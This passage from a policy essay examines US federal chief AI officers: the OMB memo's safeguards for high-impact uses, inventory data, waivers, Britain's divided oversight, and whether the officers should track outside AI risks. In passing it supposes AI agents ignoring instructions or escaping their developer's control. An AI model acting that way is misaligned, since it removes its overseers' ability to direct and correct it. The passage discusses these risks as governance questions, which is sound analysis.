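The officers have serious safety duties, but these apply to their own agency's "high-impact" AI. The 2025 memo defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on, among other things, people's rights or safety. It lists 15 kinds of use that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, assessing visa applicants and screening people for federal jobs.

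Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for these uses:

1. Test the system before relying on it.
2. Assess its likely effects in writing, and have someone in the agency who didn't help develop it review the assessment.
3. Monitor it for harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Keep suitable human oversight.
6. Give people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
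7. Invite feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

An agency that can't comply must stop using the system, but the officer can waive a practice if she finds that following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. She must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. She can also exempt small, short pilots. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that waivers already existed under the Biden administration. They are reasonable in an emergency, but they let the agency's main advocate for AI decide when its safeguards are too burdensome.

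### What the inventory shows

Each agency has to list its uses of AI at least once a year, although the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish such lists. The practice dates from an order President Trump signed in 2020, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. The latest combined inventory, from April 2026, contains 3,611 current or planned uses. Agencies classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact.

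The total has grown quickly, though sources disagree on how quickly. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at 1,757, which makes the increase 105%. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, report a 70% increase, which implies a starting figure of about 2,100. They may have used a later version of the 2024 list. The health department reported the most uses, 447, according to GovExec (2026). About half of the uses in the inventory had reached at least the pilot stage.

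There is less information on whether agencies follow the minimum practices. Agencies had until 30 September 2025 to publish plans for complying with the memo, but FedScoop could find only about 20. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent website that compiles the agencies' own answers, reports that for each required safeguard, roughly seven in ten agencies gave no answer. The site warns that it is not an audit. An agency that left an answer blank may have done the work without reporting it, or may have had no high-impact uses.

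In April 2026, the congressional auditor GAO found that agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases (Lyskawa, 2026, *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements*). As a result, one agency may buy a product that another has already found unreliable.

### Two posts built to speed adoption

In August 2025 the SEC, the US securities regulator, put its chief AI officer, Valerie Szczepanik, in charge of a task force to "accelerate AI integration" within the agency. A year later, the Treasury's plan for an industry-funded AI regulator would have given the SEC a role in overseeing developers, but the work announced for her task force would not have prepared her for that role.

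The Pentagon set up its Chief Digital and AI Office for a similar purpose. When it became fully operational in June 2022, the Pentagon said the office would speed the adoption of AI and data analytics (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s AI, data office fully operational as leadership posts filled*). Its first leaders included a chief of AI assurance, so it didn't ignore safety. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office under its research chief, Emil Michael, as part of an "AI-first push" (MeriTalk, *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*).

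On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's programmes will continue as before and that the office aims to create an "SI-First" military. Four other departments, including Homeland Security and State, have renamed their chief AI officers "chief SI officers", according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

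These titles are misleading. Someone worried about superintelligence, as researchers use the word, might reasonably assume that a chief SI officer's job is to guard against it, when the job may mostly be choosing chatbots.

### The same words for two jobs

The memos and the debate about frontier models share much of their vocabulary, but the words refer to different work.

| Phrase | For a chief AI officer | For someone overseeing frontier models |
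|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | The agency tries a tool before relying on it | Experts test a model before its developer releases it |
| A threat to safety | The agency's use of AI could injure someone | A model could help an attacker or escape its developer's control |
| Human oversight | A caseworker checks the software's recommendation | Engineers watch what a developer's agents are doing |
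| Stopping the system | The agency gives up the tool | The developer shuts the model down for everyone |

Confusing AI use with AI risk lets a government point to an AI officer in every agency, even though none of these officers has a duty to deal with case A (the intrusion into a public system) or case B (the biological weapon). A legislator who hears that each department has a senior official for AI risk may see less need for a new law. Officials may also assume that the chief AI officer is handling a warning from a developer, while she assumes the security staff are.

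The visa applications that Anthropic's model sent to the State Department in 2026 show where the officer's duties end. If the department used AI to assess visa applicants, its chief AI officer would have to make sure that the system met the minimum practices. But the model that filled in the forms belonged to Anthropic, so it would not appear in her inventory, and she had no authority over the company's tests. The government's general cyber-security rules cover the defence of the website, and the memo does not change them.

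Case B is similar. The 15 presumed high-impact uses include work with hazardous biological agents, but the entry applies only when an agency's own decisions or actions rely on AI, for instance in a government laboratory. If a company sold the public a model that helped novices make a weapon, the health department's officer could keep the department from using it, but the public could still buy it.

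### Case C in a federal office

The officers matter much more for case C, the hiring system, when the employer is a federal agency. The memo presumes that screening for federal jobs is high-impact, so the agency would have to test the software before using it, even if the vendor kept the code secret. The agency's written assessment would also have to consider unlawful discrimination. A rejected applicant should be able to ask for a human review where appropriate.

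This is better protection than many applicants to private companies get, because the agency has to look for the problem before anyone complains. But the agency could decide that the software's score is not a "principal basis" for its decisions and skip the minimum practices, although it would have to document its reasons. The independent reviewer also works for the same agency. And the memo creates no rights for the public, so an applicant who wanted to sue would have to rely on discrimination law.

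The officers' council could help detect bias too small for one agency to notice. Suppose the software rejects 12% of qualified applicants with disabilities but 10% of other qualified applicants. An agency with 200 qualified applicants with disabilities would reject about 24 instead of 20, which could easily be chance. If 20 such agencies combined their records, they would see about 480 rejections instead of 400, which would be very hard to explain by chance.

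Shared records would be especially useful because many agencies now have access to models from the same few companies. Felt and Pan (2026), in *Governance of AI*, name Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the suppliers, and report that agencies apply the memos unevenly. A fault in one supplier's model could therefore affect applicants across the government, but only the more careful agencies would check for it.

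### Britain's divided responsibility

Britain has had trouble deciding who is in charge even of the government's own use of AI. *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (March 2024), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found that the Cabinet Office and the science and technology department, DSIT, shared responsibility for AI, but their draft strategy for adoption in the public sector didn't name either as its overall owner.

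Of the 87 public bodies that answered the auditors' survey, 37% had deployed AI. Among the 32 of these that answered a question about ownership, 24 always or usually had a named person responsible for each use. But only 30% of all 87 bodies had risk and quality checks that explicitly covered AI. Naming an owner for a tool is fairly easy, since somebody bought it, but the owner may not have a good way to check it.

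The auditors also found that the groups overseeing adoption were largely separate from those overseeing wider AI policy. They warned that this separation could lose the benefits of coordination and recommended that the two departments work together more closely. The recommendation is fair because a department that uses an AI agent may be the first to see it ignore instructions, and the people responsible for frontier models should hear about it.

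After the 2024 election, the new government moved the Cabinet Office's main digital teams into DSIT, which brought most of the central work on AI adoption into one department. But by late August 2026, the government had moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office. If the digital teams stayed in DSIT, responsibility is again divided between the two departments, but in a different way than before.

### Should the officers cover outside risks too?

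A government could expand the role so that each chief AI officer also monitors AI risks that arise outside the agency but fall within its field. The health department's officer would track models that help with biological weapons, and the energy department's officer would track AI threats to the power grid.

This has some advantages. The officers already exist, have access to their agency's leaders, and can compare notes through their council. They also work close to the specialists whom a central AI regulator would have to borrow. OMB could add the duty with a new memo, without waiting for Congress.

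Contracts to buy AI could give the officers some information that the law doesn't. An agency could refuse to sign a contract unless the supplier promised to report serious incidents, including those in its internal tests. If OpenAI had made such a promise to an American agency, the agency might have learned of the Medicare breach soon after the company documented it in August 2026. But a contract binds only companies that want the government's business, and an agency that depends on a model may be reluctant to cancel its contract.

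The main difficulty is that the same person would both promote AI and warn about it. If a third of an agency's 400 AI tools ran on one company's model, an officer who reported that model as dangerous would put about 130 of her own projects in doubt. Carrigan found that agencies do worse when they must both support and restrain the same companies, which is a reason to take this conflict seriously.

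Chief AI officers already balance promoting AI against managing its risks, as supporters of a wider post can point out, but their incentives differ for risks outside their agencies. An officer is likely to share the blame if her agency's own software wrongly denies people benefits, so she has a selfish reason to be careful. But if she keeps quiet about a supplier's alarming test result, the harm may fall on people who have never dealt with her agency, and people may never find out that she knew.

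Many officers would also lack the time or the right skills. The memo lets an agency give the post to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, who already has computer systems to run. Dividing outside risks by field would work better for case B than for case A, because health and homeland security officials can each see why a biological weapon concerns them, but loss of control doesn't belong to any one field.

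A safer arrangement would leave AI adoption with the chief AI officer and give outside risks to a separate official in each agency, who would report directly to the deputy head. Two staff in each of the 24 largest agencies would come to 48 people. The chief AI officer would be required to tell that official whenever a supplier's model behaved dangerously. An escaped AI agent might still fall outside every agency's field, so the officials would need a central body to call that has the authority to deal with the developer.
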